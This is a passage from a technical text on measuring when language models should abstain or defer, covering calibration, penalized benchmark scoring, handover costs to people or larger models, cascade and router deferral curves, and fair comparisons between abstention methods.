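Comparing p with t requires calibrated confidence, though ranking answers does not. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows how much calibration matters by testing Qwen3-14B on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with P(True) as the confidence score, before and after calibration on 500 separate questions. The study also trained a separate selector to predict which answers were right. The coverages and utilities below are averages over t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, and the selective risks are calculated from the pooled answers given at both thresholds.

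| Method | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw P(True) | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The scores in the top two rows rank the answers identically, but the raw score did worse than always abstaining and the calibrated score did better. AUROC alone would not show this difference.

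Calibration may not carry over to other questions. The researchers had calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it still had an AUROC of 0.787, but its utility was −0.012. At t = 0.65, utility is negative if more than 35% of the selector's answers are wrong, and 45.7% were.

Part of that shortfall came from the exact-match judge. A partial human review found right answers that the judge had marked wrong, and correcting them raised the selector's utility on NQ-Open to −0.004, with an interval that included zero. Judge errors matter more as t rises, because marking a right answer wrong always lowers the total score by one point, while the highest possible utility, 1 − t, shrinks. At t = 0.9, a judge that marks 5% of right answers wrong would halve the utility of a model that answers everything correctly, from 0.10 to 0.05.

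The identity relating utility to coverage and selective risk holds only for results at a single t, as the paper warns. For calibrated P(True), applying it to the pooled figures with the average t of 0.75 gives a utility of 0.004 instead of the correct 0.024, because the system gave nearly all its answers at t = 0.65 and only two at t = 0.85.

### Benchmarks that subtract marks

Many tests award one mark for a right answer, subtract k marks for a wrong one and give zero for an abstention. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − k(1 − p) is positive, which means p > k/(k + 1). This scoring rule is the utility above divided by 1 − t, with k = t/(1 − t).

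Plain accuracy sets k, the penalty for an error, to zero, so guessing can never lower a model's score. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four right. The guessing model has the higher accuracy, 64 to 60, but if each error loses one mark, its score falls to 28 while the abstaining model still scores 60.

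*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a grader gives only ones and zeros, and zero for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews grade this way. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains false claims. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also argues that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Better models alone will therefore not remove the incentive to guess. The argument doesn't establish how many of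 today's errors result from this incentive.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a factual knowledge test that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the number of questions. Wen and colleagues list the same formula as "effective reliability". The formula sets k to 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions and still scores abstentions as zero. Its net score ranges from −100 to 100.

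Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page shows how the penalty for wrong answers affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon leads at the actual penalty of one mark, but Fable would lead if the penalty were below about half a mark.

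The company's overall Intelligence Index uses the same test differently. Accuracy counts for 10% of the Index, and another 5% depends on the *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. This combination does not set a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, answers 12% wrongly and abstains on 28%, answering one more question instead of abstaining raises its Index only if the chance of being right is above about 67%. For a model with 20% right, 40% wrong and 40% abstentions, the break-even point is about 48%.

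Benchmarks also differ in whether they tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. The AA-Omniscience prompt quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that retrieve documents before answering, subtracts four marks per error, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. It doesn't tell the systems about this penalty, so the score measures how the products behave by default, not how well they can adapt to a stated penalty.

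*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the confidence threshold t and the penalty for errors in each prompt, and doing so in established benchmarks as well as in special tests for false claims. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have announced their penalties. Stating the penalty allows a single model to be best at every penalty, whereas hiding it makes a model tuned for a different penalty look worse than it is.

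Telling a model the penalty for errors doesn't guarantee that it will use that information well. When *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* put the threshold in the prompt, the untrained Qwen3-14B still answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those wrong by exact match. Its average utility was −0.141.

### The price of a handover

Deferral needs a price per handover in place of a price per abstention, and it also has to count the person's mistakes:

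total cost = price per error × team errors + price per handover × deferrals

Let m be the probability that the model is wrong on a question, q the probability that the person is wrong, e the price of an error and h the price of a handover. Keeping the question costs e × m on average, while deferring it costs e × q + h. The system should therefore defer when:

m − q > h/e

If an error costs 10 and a handover costs 2, handing a question to a person is worthwhile only when the model's error probability exceeds the person's by more than 20 percentage points. A question that the model gets wrong 50% of the time and the person gets wrong 40% of the time should stay with the model, because the handover would cost 2 and save only 1 on average.

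If q is zero, the rule becomes m > h/e, which is Chow's rule with the handover price in place of the abstention price. The next table applies both prices to the ten answers, with the least confident answers deferred first.

| Questions deferred | Team errors | Actual cost | Cost if the person were right 70% of the time on any question | Cost if the person were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
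| 2 | 3 | 34 | 30 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 38 | 30 | 18 |
| 7 | 2 | 34 | 35 | 14 |
| 10 (person alone) | 3 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

Deferring two questions gives the same team accuracy as deferring four, but deferring four costs more because of the extra handovers. The person working alone is as accurate as either team but costs far more.

An evaluator who assumes a perfect person would recommend deferring seven questions and predict a cost of 14. The actual cost would be 34, the same as for deferring only two. No deferral rule could achieve 14. Even deferring only D and I, the two questions on which the person corrects the model, would cost 24, because the model and the person are both wrong on G and J.

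With four deferrals, the original confidence score has a cost of 38, while the alternative score from the previous section, which defers D, G, H and I, has a cost of 28.

In Xu and colleagues' study, people were wrong more often than the model on the low-confidence questions, so deferring those questions to them would have raised the total cost even if they had worked for free.

### Errors of unequal harm

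With a single error price, a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong publication date. If errors on question D cost 50 and all others still cost 10, deferring two questions costs 74, because the model still answers D wrongly. Deferring seven still costs 34. The two options cost the same when every error cost 10, but deferring seven now costs less than half as much, although coverage, selective risk and team accuracy haven't changed.

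The rule for deferral still works if each question has its own error price. With a handover price of 2, the model's error probability must exceed the person's by 20 percentage points to justify deferring an ordinary question, but by only 4 points for question D. The system has to estimate the stakes before it knows whether the answer is wrong, for instance from the question's subject. If the model's errors do more harm than the person's, perhaps because users are less likely to check them, they also need a higher price.

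Artificial Analysis penalizes hallucinations by severity in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. A task scores zero if the documents contain even one material hallucination, however well they meet the other criteria. Minor hallucinations are reported but don't lower the score. Automated judges rate the severity of each hallucination, so mistaking a minor one for a material one can remove all the credit for a task.

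### Expert time and queues

The simplest way to estimate a handover's price is to work out what the expert's time costs. If an expert costs $100 an hour and spends six minutes on each question, a handover costs $10. If each error costs $50, the price ratio h/e is 0.2, as in the example above. Deferred questions may take longer than average, so an evaluator should time experts on those questions. At 18 minutes each, the ratio would be 0.6, and keeping all ten answers would be cheapest.

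Expert time may also be limited. If one expert can take at most four of the ten questions, an evaluator who assumes the expert is perfect would defer four, at a real cost of 38. Deferring only two would cost 34 and leave half the expert's capacity free. When more questions are worth deferring than the expert can take, the expert should get those with the largest expected saving, e × (m − q).

When questions wait in a queue, each deferral can also delay later questions. Saketos and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a handover and 0.03 for each round that a question waits. In each round of their experiments, one question arrives and the experts finish one with probability 0.35. The system defers when the expected penalty for a model error exceeds the handover penalty plus the expected penalty for the added waiting.

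If waiting were free, the system would defer any question on which the model's accuracy was below 75%. For the final round, when there are no later decisions to consider, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

The system can't defer a question when the queue already holds eight. These thresholds are based on the assumption that the experts are always right. If the experts sometimes made mistakes, all the thresholds would be lower, because deferring would prevent fewer errors.

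A queue also changes how an evaluator has to run the test. The system may answer a question itself when the queue is long but defer the same question when the queue is short, so no single confidence threshold describes it. The evaluator has to replay the questions in order of arrival with realistic service times, and penalize any still waiting at the end. In Saketos and colleagues' experiments, methods that took account of the queue generally beat methods that ignored it by a wide margin when experts couldn't always clear a question before the next arrived. They had no such advantage when experts always could, because no queue formed.

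### When nobody knows the prices

Operators often can't say what an error costs, but an evaluator can still show how the best choice depends on the price ratio. Dividing the total cost by the price of an error gives:

cost in errors = team errors + (h/e) × deferrals

For a fixed threshold, this is a straight line when plotted against h/e. It starts at the number of team errors and rises with a slope equal to the number of deferrals. The lowest line at each ratio identifies the best threshold, and two lines cross where:

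h/e = difference in team errors ÷ difference in deferrals

Deferring seven of the ten questions instead of two prevents one more error and takes five more handovers, so those lines cross at 1/5. The operator then only has to decide whether preventing one error is worth five handovers. The next table gives the best number of deferrals for each range of ratios.

| Price ratio h/e | Best number to defer | Number recommended if the person were perfect |
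|---|---|---|
| below 0.20 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.20 to 0.33 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| above 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Making two deferrals costs the same as making seven because the example prices of 10 and 2 are exactly on a boundary. Assuming that the person is perfect leads to too many deferrals at every ratio between 0.20 and 1. At a ratio of 0.3, the number of deferrals chosen under that assumption would cost the equivalent of 4.1 errors, which is worse than the 4 errors from never deferring.

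The same plot can compare methods, with one curve for each method at its best thresholds. As with coverage at a fixed risk, the evaluator should choose those thresholds on separate questions. The report can then state the range of ratios in which each method performs best and mark the range the operator considers plausible. If one method performs best throughout the plausible range, nobody needs to agree on an exact ratio.

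For abstention, t takes the place of the price ratio. On NQ-Open, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found that the trained selector had higher utility than calibrated P(True) at t = 0.65 (−0.016 against −0.060) but lower utility at t = 0.85 (−0.008 against −0.002). The average over the two thresholds favours the selector and hides this reversal. At t = 0.85, calibrated P(True) had the higher utility because it abstained on all but one of the 500 questions, and its one answer was wrong.

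The boundaries between ranges are also estimates, and they can shift a lot when the test set is small. If the person had answered D wrongly, deferring seven of the ten questions would not be the cheapest choice at any handover price above zero. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the questions, recomputing the boundaries each time and reporting an interval for each one.

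## Measuring deferral to a stronger model

In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers every question first. The system keeps the cheap model's confident answers and uses a more expensive model's answers to the other questions. Evaluators calculate team accuracy the same way as when a model defers to a person, but here they can run the expensive model on every test question, including those the cascade would never send it. They therefore have little reason to assume that the expensive model never errs.

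A *router* is similar, but it picks a model before any model has answered. The measures below apply to both systems, although the two have different costs.

### The deferral curve

In *R2-ROUTER*, Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026) evaluate routers with a *deferral curve*, which plots the average quality of the final answers against total cost. They summarise the curve with three numbers: the area under it, its highest point (*peak quality*), and the lowest relative cost at which the system matches the most accurate single model (*query-normalised cost*). Other papers put the share of deferred questions on the horizontal axis instead of cost.

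This example adds two hypothetical large models to the small model from the table of ten answers. The older large model gets the same seven questions right as the person did. The newer one also gets B and G right, for nine out of ten. A large model's answer costs 1 and a small model's answer costs 0.2. The cascade defers the small model's least confident answers first.

| Questions deferred | Average cost | Accuracy with older large model | Accuracy with newer large model |
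|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 70% | 80% |
| 7 | 0.9 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 70% | 90% |

The area under the curve of quality against deferral rate, computed with the trapezoid rule over all eleven points, is 0.705 with the older model and 0.785 with the newer one. Peak quality rises from 80% to 90%. The deferral rate needed to match the best single model worsens from 0.4 to 0.9, because the quality to match rises from 70% to 90%. The small model, its confidence scores and the order of deferral are the same in both columns, so none of these changes reflects a better or worse deferral rule.

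Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, note that the accuracies of the two models determine the absolute size of the area, so the area is mostly useful for ranking methods on the same pair of models. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) gives a real example from German-to-French translation. Every cascade deferred to the same 70-billion-parameter model, and the deferral rule used the average log-probability per token.

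| Small model | Area, random deferral | Area, deferral by confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.006 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | 0.561 | 0.589 | 0.028 |

The Llama cascade has much the larger area, but its confidence score adds less than a quarter as much as FLAN-T5's.

The query-normalised cost, like coverage at a fixed risk, is unreliable where the curve is nearly flat. When Xue and colleagues tested routers on subjects outside the training data, their own router had an area of 0.71 and a peak quality of 0.83, against 0.67 and 0.82 for the next best. The query-normalised costs were 0.26 and 0.56, which makes the improvement look much larger.

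### Two reference lines

An evaluator can separate the deferral rule's performance from the models' performance by comparing the curve with the worst result worth considering and the best possible result.

Random deferral gives the lower line. Its expected accuracy lies on the straight line between the small model's accuracy and the large model's, as *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains, so there is no need to simulate it.

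The upper line requires both models' marks on every question. It defers questions in this order:

1. those that only the large model gets right, each of which raises accuracy;
2. those that both get right or both get wrong, which change nothing;
3. those that only the small model gets right, each of which lowers accuracy.

With the older large model, accuracy reaches 80% after D and I are deferred and stays there until the last deferral, B, lowers it to 70%.

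Some papers use a simpler upper line. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the small model also makes every mistake the large model makes. Under that assumption, no combination of the two models can be more accurate than the large model alone, so the best curve climbs to the large model's accuracy and stays flat. In the example, this line would rise to 70% after one deferral and have an area of 0.695. The real cascade's area is 0.705, so an evaluator using this line would find that the cascade scored above the supposed maximum.

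With both lines in place, a normalised score is easy to define:

share of gap closed = (area − random area) ÷ (best possible area − random area)

| | Older large model | Newer large model | Large model assumed perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of large model | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Area, random deferral | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Area, deferral by confidence | 0.705 | 0.785 | 0.880 |
| Area, best possible | 0.775 | 0.855 | 0.920 |
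| Share of gap closed | 44% | 33% | 67% |

The newer model raises the area but lowers the share of the gap that the confidence score closes. An identity from Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, explains why. Let s and l be the accuracies of the small and large models. Averaged over all deferral rates:

gain over random deferral = s(1 − s)(AUROC for small − ½) − l(1 − l)(AUROC for large − ½)

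The first AUROC measures how well the small model's confidence score predicts its own correctness, and the second measures how well the same score predicts the large model's correctness. For the ten answers, the first term is 0.24 × 0.333 = 0.080. The second is 0.21 × 0.119 = 0.025 with the older large model and 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 with the newer one. Subtracting the second term from the first gives gains of 0.055 and 0.035, which match the table.

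The newer model's only remaining error is on J, the question the small model is least sure about. The score therefore predicts the newer model's mistakes perfectly. This is bad for the cascade, because the first question it defers is one the newer model also gets wrong.

### The trade-off gain ratio

In *SATER*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a similar score called the *trade-off gain ratio*. It divides the router's gain over random routing by the gain of the best possible routing, with cost on the horizontal axis. They object to measures based on how much of the accuracy gap between the two models a router recovers. If the large model is only two points better, a router can recover the whole gap by correcting two questions in a hundred, even if it sends many easy questions to the wrong model.

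The ratio differs from the share of the gap closed in that it assumes the large model answers everything correctly. Shen and colleagues argue that hard questions should go to the large model even when it will fail, because its wrong answers tend to be more informative, because future models will solve some of these questions, and because a router should not improve its score by keeping hard questions from the large model. They acknowledge that someone who only wants to save money should not send the large model questions it will fail, and say that the ratio can be calculated from its real answers instead.

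If every question costs the same, the version that assumes a perfect large model equals 2 × AUROC − 1. For the ten answers, that is 67% whichever large model the cascade uses. This version is a reasonable measure of the confidence score. As a measure of the cascade, it repeats the error of assuming a perfect fallback, and here it would not show the drop from 44% to 33%.

Dividing a router's gain by the best possible gain makes question sets easier to compare. For Llama 3.1 8B, the router from Shen and colleagues had an area of 0.655 on MMLU, a multi-subject test, and 0.622 on the mathematics set MATH-500, where random routing scores 0.5 on both. The ratios of actual to best possible gain were 0.47 on MMLU and 0.61 on MATH-500, so the router came closer to the best possible result on mathematics. Its area was lower there because the small model solved fewer of the problems, which left fewer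 that a good router could keep on the small model.

### When the small model's confidence is enough

A good deferral decision depends on both models' chances of being right, but the small model's confidence directly estimates only its own. That confidence is still enough to decide when to defer if the large model's advantage grows steadily as the small model's confidence falls. The next table shows one invented large model that meets this condition and one that doesn't. Both are 80% accurate overall.

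| Third of the questions | Small model | Large model, same accuracy everywhere | Large model that finds the same questions hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 20% | 80% | 45% |
| Middle | 60% | 80% | 97% |
| Most confident | 90% | 80% | 98% |

The small model alone scores 56.7%. Deferring a random third of the questions would give 64.4% with either large model. Deferring the third on which the small model is least confident gives 76.7% with the first large model but only 65.0% with the second, barely better than deferring at random. With the second large model, deferring the middle third by confidence instead, and not the hardest questions, would give 69.0%.

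According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), deferring by confidence often performs as well as more complicated methods, even though it ignores the later model's errors. The paper finds that this approach can fail when the later model is a specialist that is good at only some questions, when the labels are noisy, or when the test questions differ from the training data.

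Deferring by confidence can help only if the confidence score carries information about the small model's own errors. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that make decisions in games and can defer to a slower one. When the fast model's AUROC was 0.89, deferring by confidence beat random deferral by 15 percentage points. The gain was 5 points at an AUROC of 0.77, and there was no gain for two models with an AUROC of about 0.6.

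In the same study, the best cascade beat random deferral by 13 points on held-out games, with an interval from 8 to 18, but its lead over the better of its two models was 5 points, with an interval from −12 to 11. The gain over random deferral shows that the cascade chose well which decisions to defer, but does not show that it was more accurate than using the better model throughout. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares its deferral rule with random deferral and the best possible choice, but claims no improvement over the small model alone because no interval had been computed for that difference.

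Warren and Dras used a tiny extra model that reads the question and predicts how reliable the large model's answer would be, without calling the large model. They combined this prediction with the small model's internal activations, using Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the area was 0.677 with random deferral, 0.708 with the small model's highest option probability, and 0.722 with the combined method.

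The combined method needed to defer only 8.6% of the questions to beat the accuracy that the simpler score reached by deferring 20%. Warren and Dras estimate that this cut the total cost by 29%. However, more than half of the increase in area came from the small model's activations, and on two of the five question sets the prediction about the large model slightly reduced the area.

### Adding more models to a cascade

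Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 among the larger ones, and tested them on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, factual questions and code. He used nine deferral scores, each calculated from a single answer. For each budget, he chose the models and thresholds by exhaustive search on half the questions and tested the result on the other half, repeating this with 50 random splits.

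Cascades of at most two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model within the same budget. They did not necessarily beat the most accurate model in the pool, which at most budgets was too expensive to use for every question. Choosing a single affordable model can also leave part of the budget unspent, and even random deferral could spend that money on a stronger model.

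Allowing three, four or five models in a cascade barely improved accuracy. Average test accuracy did not improve in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Overfitting explains some of this, since the search has more combinations to choose from. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting could not reduce the gain, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

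To find out whether better confidence scores would change this, he simulated scores that predicted the current model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.90. In one version, the scores reflected only whether that model was right. In another, they also reflected how many of the other seven models got the question wrong, as much as possible without lowering the AUROC. The table shows the results at the first stage of cascades with up to three models.

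| Benchmark | AUROC for the later answer: own correctness only | AUROC for the later answer: shared difficulty added | Gain over random: own correctness only | Gain over random: shared difficulty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5.7 points | 2.0 points |
| MATH | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.9 points | −1.1 points |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.2 points | −1.8 points |
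| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.3 points | −0.1 points |

The usual AUROC does not distinguish the two versions of the simulated scores, but on three benchmarks, adding shared difficulty turned a clear gain over random deferral into a loss. It also erased the gains from adding a third model, which had raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. Real scores probably contain a good deal of shared difficulty, since obscure or badly worded questions lower most models' confidence. The experiment used one pool of models and one way of building the simulated scores, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

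### Cheap and costly judges that make the same mistakes

Grading suits a cascade because most verdicts are easy and the volume is large. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The test used 5,003 grading decisions from nine sets with human labels. The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

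Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Despite the differences in design, 96.0% of the 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been about 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer on comparable items. For the Decider, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. Human raters disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors that had several ratings, so some of these "errors" may be defensible.

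As with deferral to people, a cascade can beat its fallback only on the items it keeps, and only Jev got the right answer on few of those. When thresholds were chosen on one half of the items and tested on the other, no cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average, and the cascade did worse on six of the nine sets. Even choosing thresholds on the test items gained at most 2.7 points with these fallbacks, whichever way Rao and Callison-Burch ran the language models.

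On seven of the nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. The cascade's cost ranged from 6.6% of the judge's on a set of chemistry answers to 99.8% on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. On ELLIPSE, Jev's confidence did not predict its errors, so the cascade deferred nearly everything.

How good a cascade looks also depends on what it is compared with. On ELLIPSE, a cascade starting with the Decider beat its fallback by 17.4 points. But the Decider alone beat the best such cascade by 3.7 points when it was asked for a score instead of a choice between labels.

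### Where deferral helps on one task and hurts on another

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used cascades made entirely of decision models to check whether a text contains a given kind of error. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on texts with the error and the accuracy on texts without it. The most accurate model goes first and defers to weaker ones, which reverses the usual order. This tests whether a weaker model can help on items where the strongest one is uncertain.

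Liu and colleagues tested cascades of up to three models. They tried deferral rates from 0% to 50% at both handovers, for a total of 36 combinations for each error type.

| Type of error | Best first-stage deferral rate | Gain over strongest model, best rates | Gain, rates chosen on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 30% | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Invents or overstates facts | 20% | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
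| Conflicts with the supplied source | 20% | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Contradicts itself | 0% | none | none |
| Breaks the instructions | 10% | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |

For the first three types, accuracy peaked at these moderate rates and fell when the cascade deferred more. For self-contradiction, every deferral rate tested made the result worse. The gain on broken instructions was too small to distinguish from zero.

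Error overlap is a likely explanation. When the strongest model was paired with each of the other decision models, both were wrong on 51% to 57% of the self-contradiction items that at least one of them got wrong. This was the highest overlap of any type. The models' confidence was also less reliable on self-contradictions and broken instructions than on most other types.

On the first three types, the cascades cost 1% to 3% as much as GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and were at least as accurate with the best rates. With rates chosen on other items, their small leads over GPT-6 Sol were no longer statistically significant. Even those figures may be slightly optimistic, because Liu and colleagues used all the items to choose the models and their order.

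### Costs that are easy to leave out

A deferral rate is not a cost. When a cascade defers, it has already paid for the small model's answer, which it then throws away. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, the small model costs 20% as much as the large one, so a cascade that defers everything costs 1.2 times as much as the large model alone. Let s be the small model's price relative to the large model's, K the number of answers it generates for each question, and d the share of questions deferred. If answers have similar lengths, then:

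relative cost = K × s + d

The cascade is cheaper than the large model only when the deferral rate d is below 1 − K × s. If the small model generates one answer per question at a fifth of the large model's price, the cascade saves money only if it defers less than 80% of questions.

K can be large for sampling-based scores such as semantic entropy. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a token from the large model cost 13.75 times as much as one from the small model. Ten samples from the small model would then cost 73% as much as one answer from the large model, and the cascade would save money only if it deferred fewer than 27% of the questions. Bouchard left sampling-based scores out of his comparison for this reason.

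The discarded answers also change the random baseline. Random deferral needs no confidence score, so a random router can call just one model per question. Suppose a cascade takes ten samples at that price and defers 20% of the questions, for a relative cost of 0.93. For the same money, a random router could send 92% of the questions to the large model. A confidence score that beats random deferral at equal deferral rates can easily do worse than it at equal cost.

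Large models also tend to write more when a question is hard, and a cascade mostly defers hard questions. Shen and colleagues treated every answer from the large model as having the model's average length for the question set, so that very long answers would not distort their curves. This makes the curves smoother but probably underestimates how many tokens deferral uses. Counting the tokens the large model writes for the deferred questions avoids this problem.

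Systems that defer can also keep users waiting. Shen and colleagues measure the wait in output tokens, which don't depend on the hardware. They report the wait when the small model's answer stands separately from the extra wait before the large model starts when it doesn't. With ten samples from the original Llama 3.1 8B, these waits averaged 199 and 304 tokens over six question sets. After the team trained the model to answer briefly and to refuse questions beyond its ability, the averages were 73 and 6. A single average over all questions would obscure the second improvement, which benefits only the users whose questions the system defers.

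## Making comparisons between methods fair

A cascade that beats random deferral when both defer equally often can lose to it when both cost the same. Many other comparisons are misleading for a similar reason, because the methods differ in something besides how well they choose when to answer. They may answer different shares of the questions or rate different sets of answers, or one may have learned from thousands of labelled examples.

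### Two confidence scores

The cleanest way to compare confidence scores is to generate one set of answers, grade each answer once and compute every score for those same answers. Any difference in AUROC or AURC then comes from the scores, apart from chance and judge errors that favour one of them.

A comparison can be unfair if one method drops its malformed answers and another doesn't, because they are then scored on different questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the questions on which every method produced a valid output. Most failures came from models without extra training, so counting failures as errors would have made the trained models look better by comparison. But users do see failures, so the evaluator should also report how many questions this rule removed.

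Scores also differ in how much computation they need. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) timed several methods for detecting false answers. A classifier that uses token probabilities added 2 milliseconds per question, and a probe of the model's internal activations added 111 milliseconds. A method that checks several sampled answers against each other needed ten more runs of the model.

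The extra runs may add little. In *The Alignment Tax*, a single-author preprint, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers were grouped as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC among them is 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are and needs no extra samples, reached 0.60 on the same questions. The 40% depends on how the answers are grouped, and another grouping rule gave 79%. The comparison also understates what sampling can do, because semantic entropy may still separate these questions from the other 60%.

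A fair comparison also accounts for the labels each method needs. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on graded answers to as many as 10,000 questions from the same source as the test questions. Sequence probability needs no such training, so an evaluator should say which scores used labels and, if possible, also test the probes on questions from another source.

### Two models with different accuracy

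AURC depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, so a comparison between models needs accuracy and AUROC as well. AURC alone can hide a decline in ranking when accuracy improves. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to answer more accurately, with no reward for abstaining, and tested them on three sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set, but AUROC often fell, particularly for Llama 3.1 8B when the confidence score did not come from a trained probe.

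AURC still improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, including many where AUROC had fallen. In those cases, reporting only AURC would have made the models look better at abstaining, although their confidence scores had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### A trained abstainer against a threshold

Some models learn during training to say "I don't know". Such a model has one coverage and one selective risk, so it is a single point on the risk-coverage plot, while a model with an adjustable threshold has a curve. AURC is the area under that curve, so it can't be used to compare the two models. Comparing selective accuracy alone favours the model that answers fewer questions.

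Zhang and colleagues give an example with two hypothetical models:

| | Cautious model | Less cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Selective accuracy | 99% | 90% |
| Right answers, share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

The cautious model has higher selective accuracy and fewer wrong answers, but neither result shows that it is better at choosing when to answer. If the less cautious model answered only its most confident 5%, it might also be right 99% of the time. The ten answers from the first section show the same effect within one model. Stopping after C gives a selective accuracy of 100% and stopping after F gives 83%, although the answers and confidence scores are the same.

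Combining right and wrong answers into one number doesn't solve the problem, because any such number assigns abstaining a value relative to answering correctly or incorrectly, as the benchmark scores described earlier do.

*Matched coverage* avoids this by comparing methods where each answers the same share of questions:

1. Run the trained model on the test questions and count the answers it gives, right or wrong. Call this number k.
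2. Rank the other model's answers by confidence and accept the top k, choosing at random among any that tie at the cut-off.
3. Compare the selective risks of the two sets of k answers.

Step 2 uses the confidence scores on the test questions but not their marks, so it can't favour the threshold method by picking a threshold that happens to score well on those questions.

### Results at matched coverage

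Zhang and colleagues used this test on three ways of training a model to abstain. R-Tuning teaches the model to say, after its answer, whether it is sure. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in its standard form, 0 for an abstention. UCPO is similar but adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

The baselines for each method were a threshold on the same starting model and a threshold on a version trained only for accuracy. The table gives selective risks averaged over three question sets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each row has its own coverages, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

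| Trained method | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
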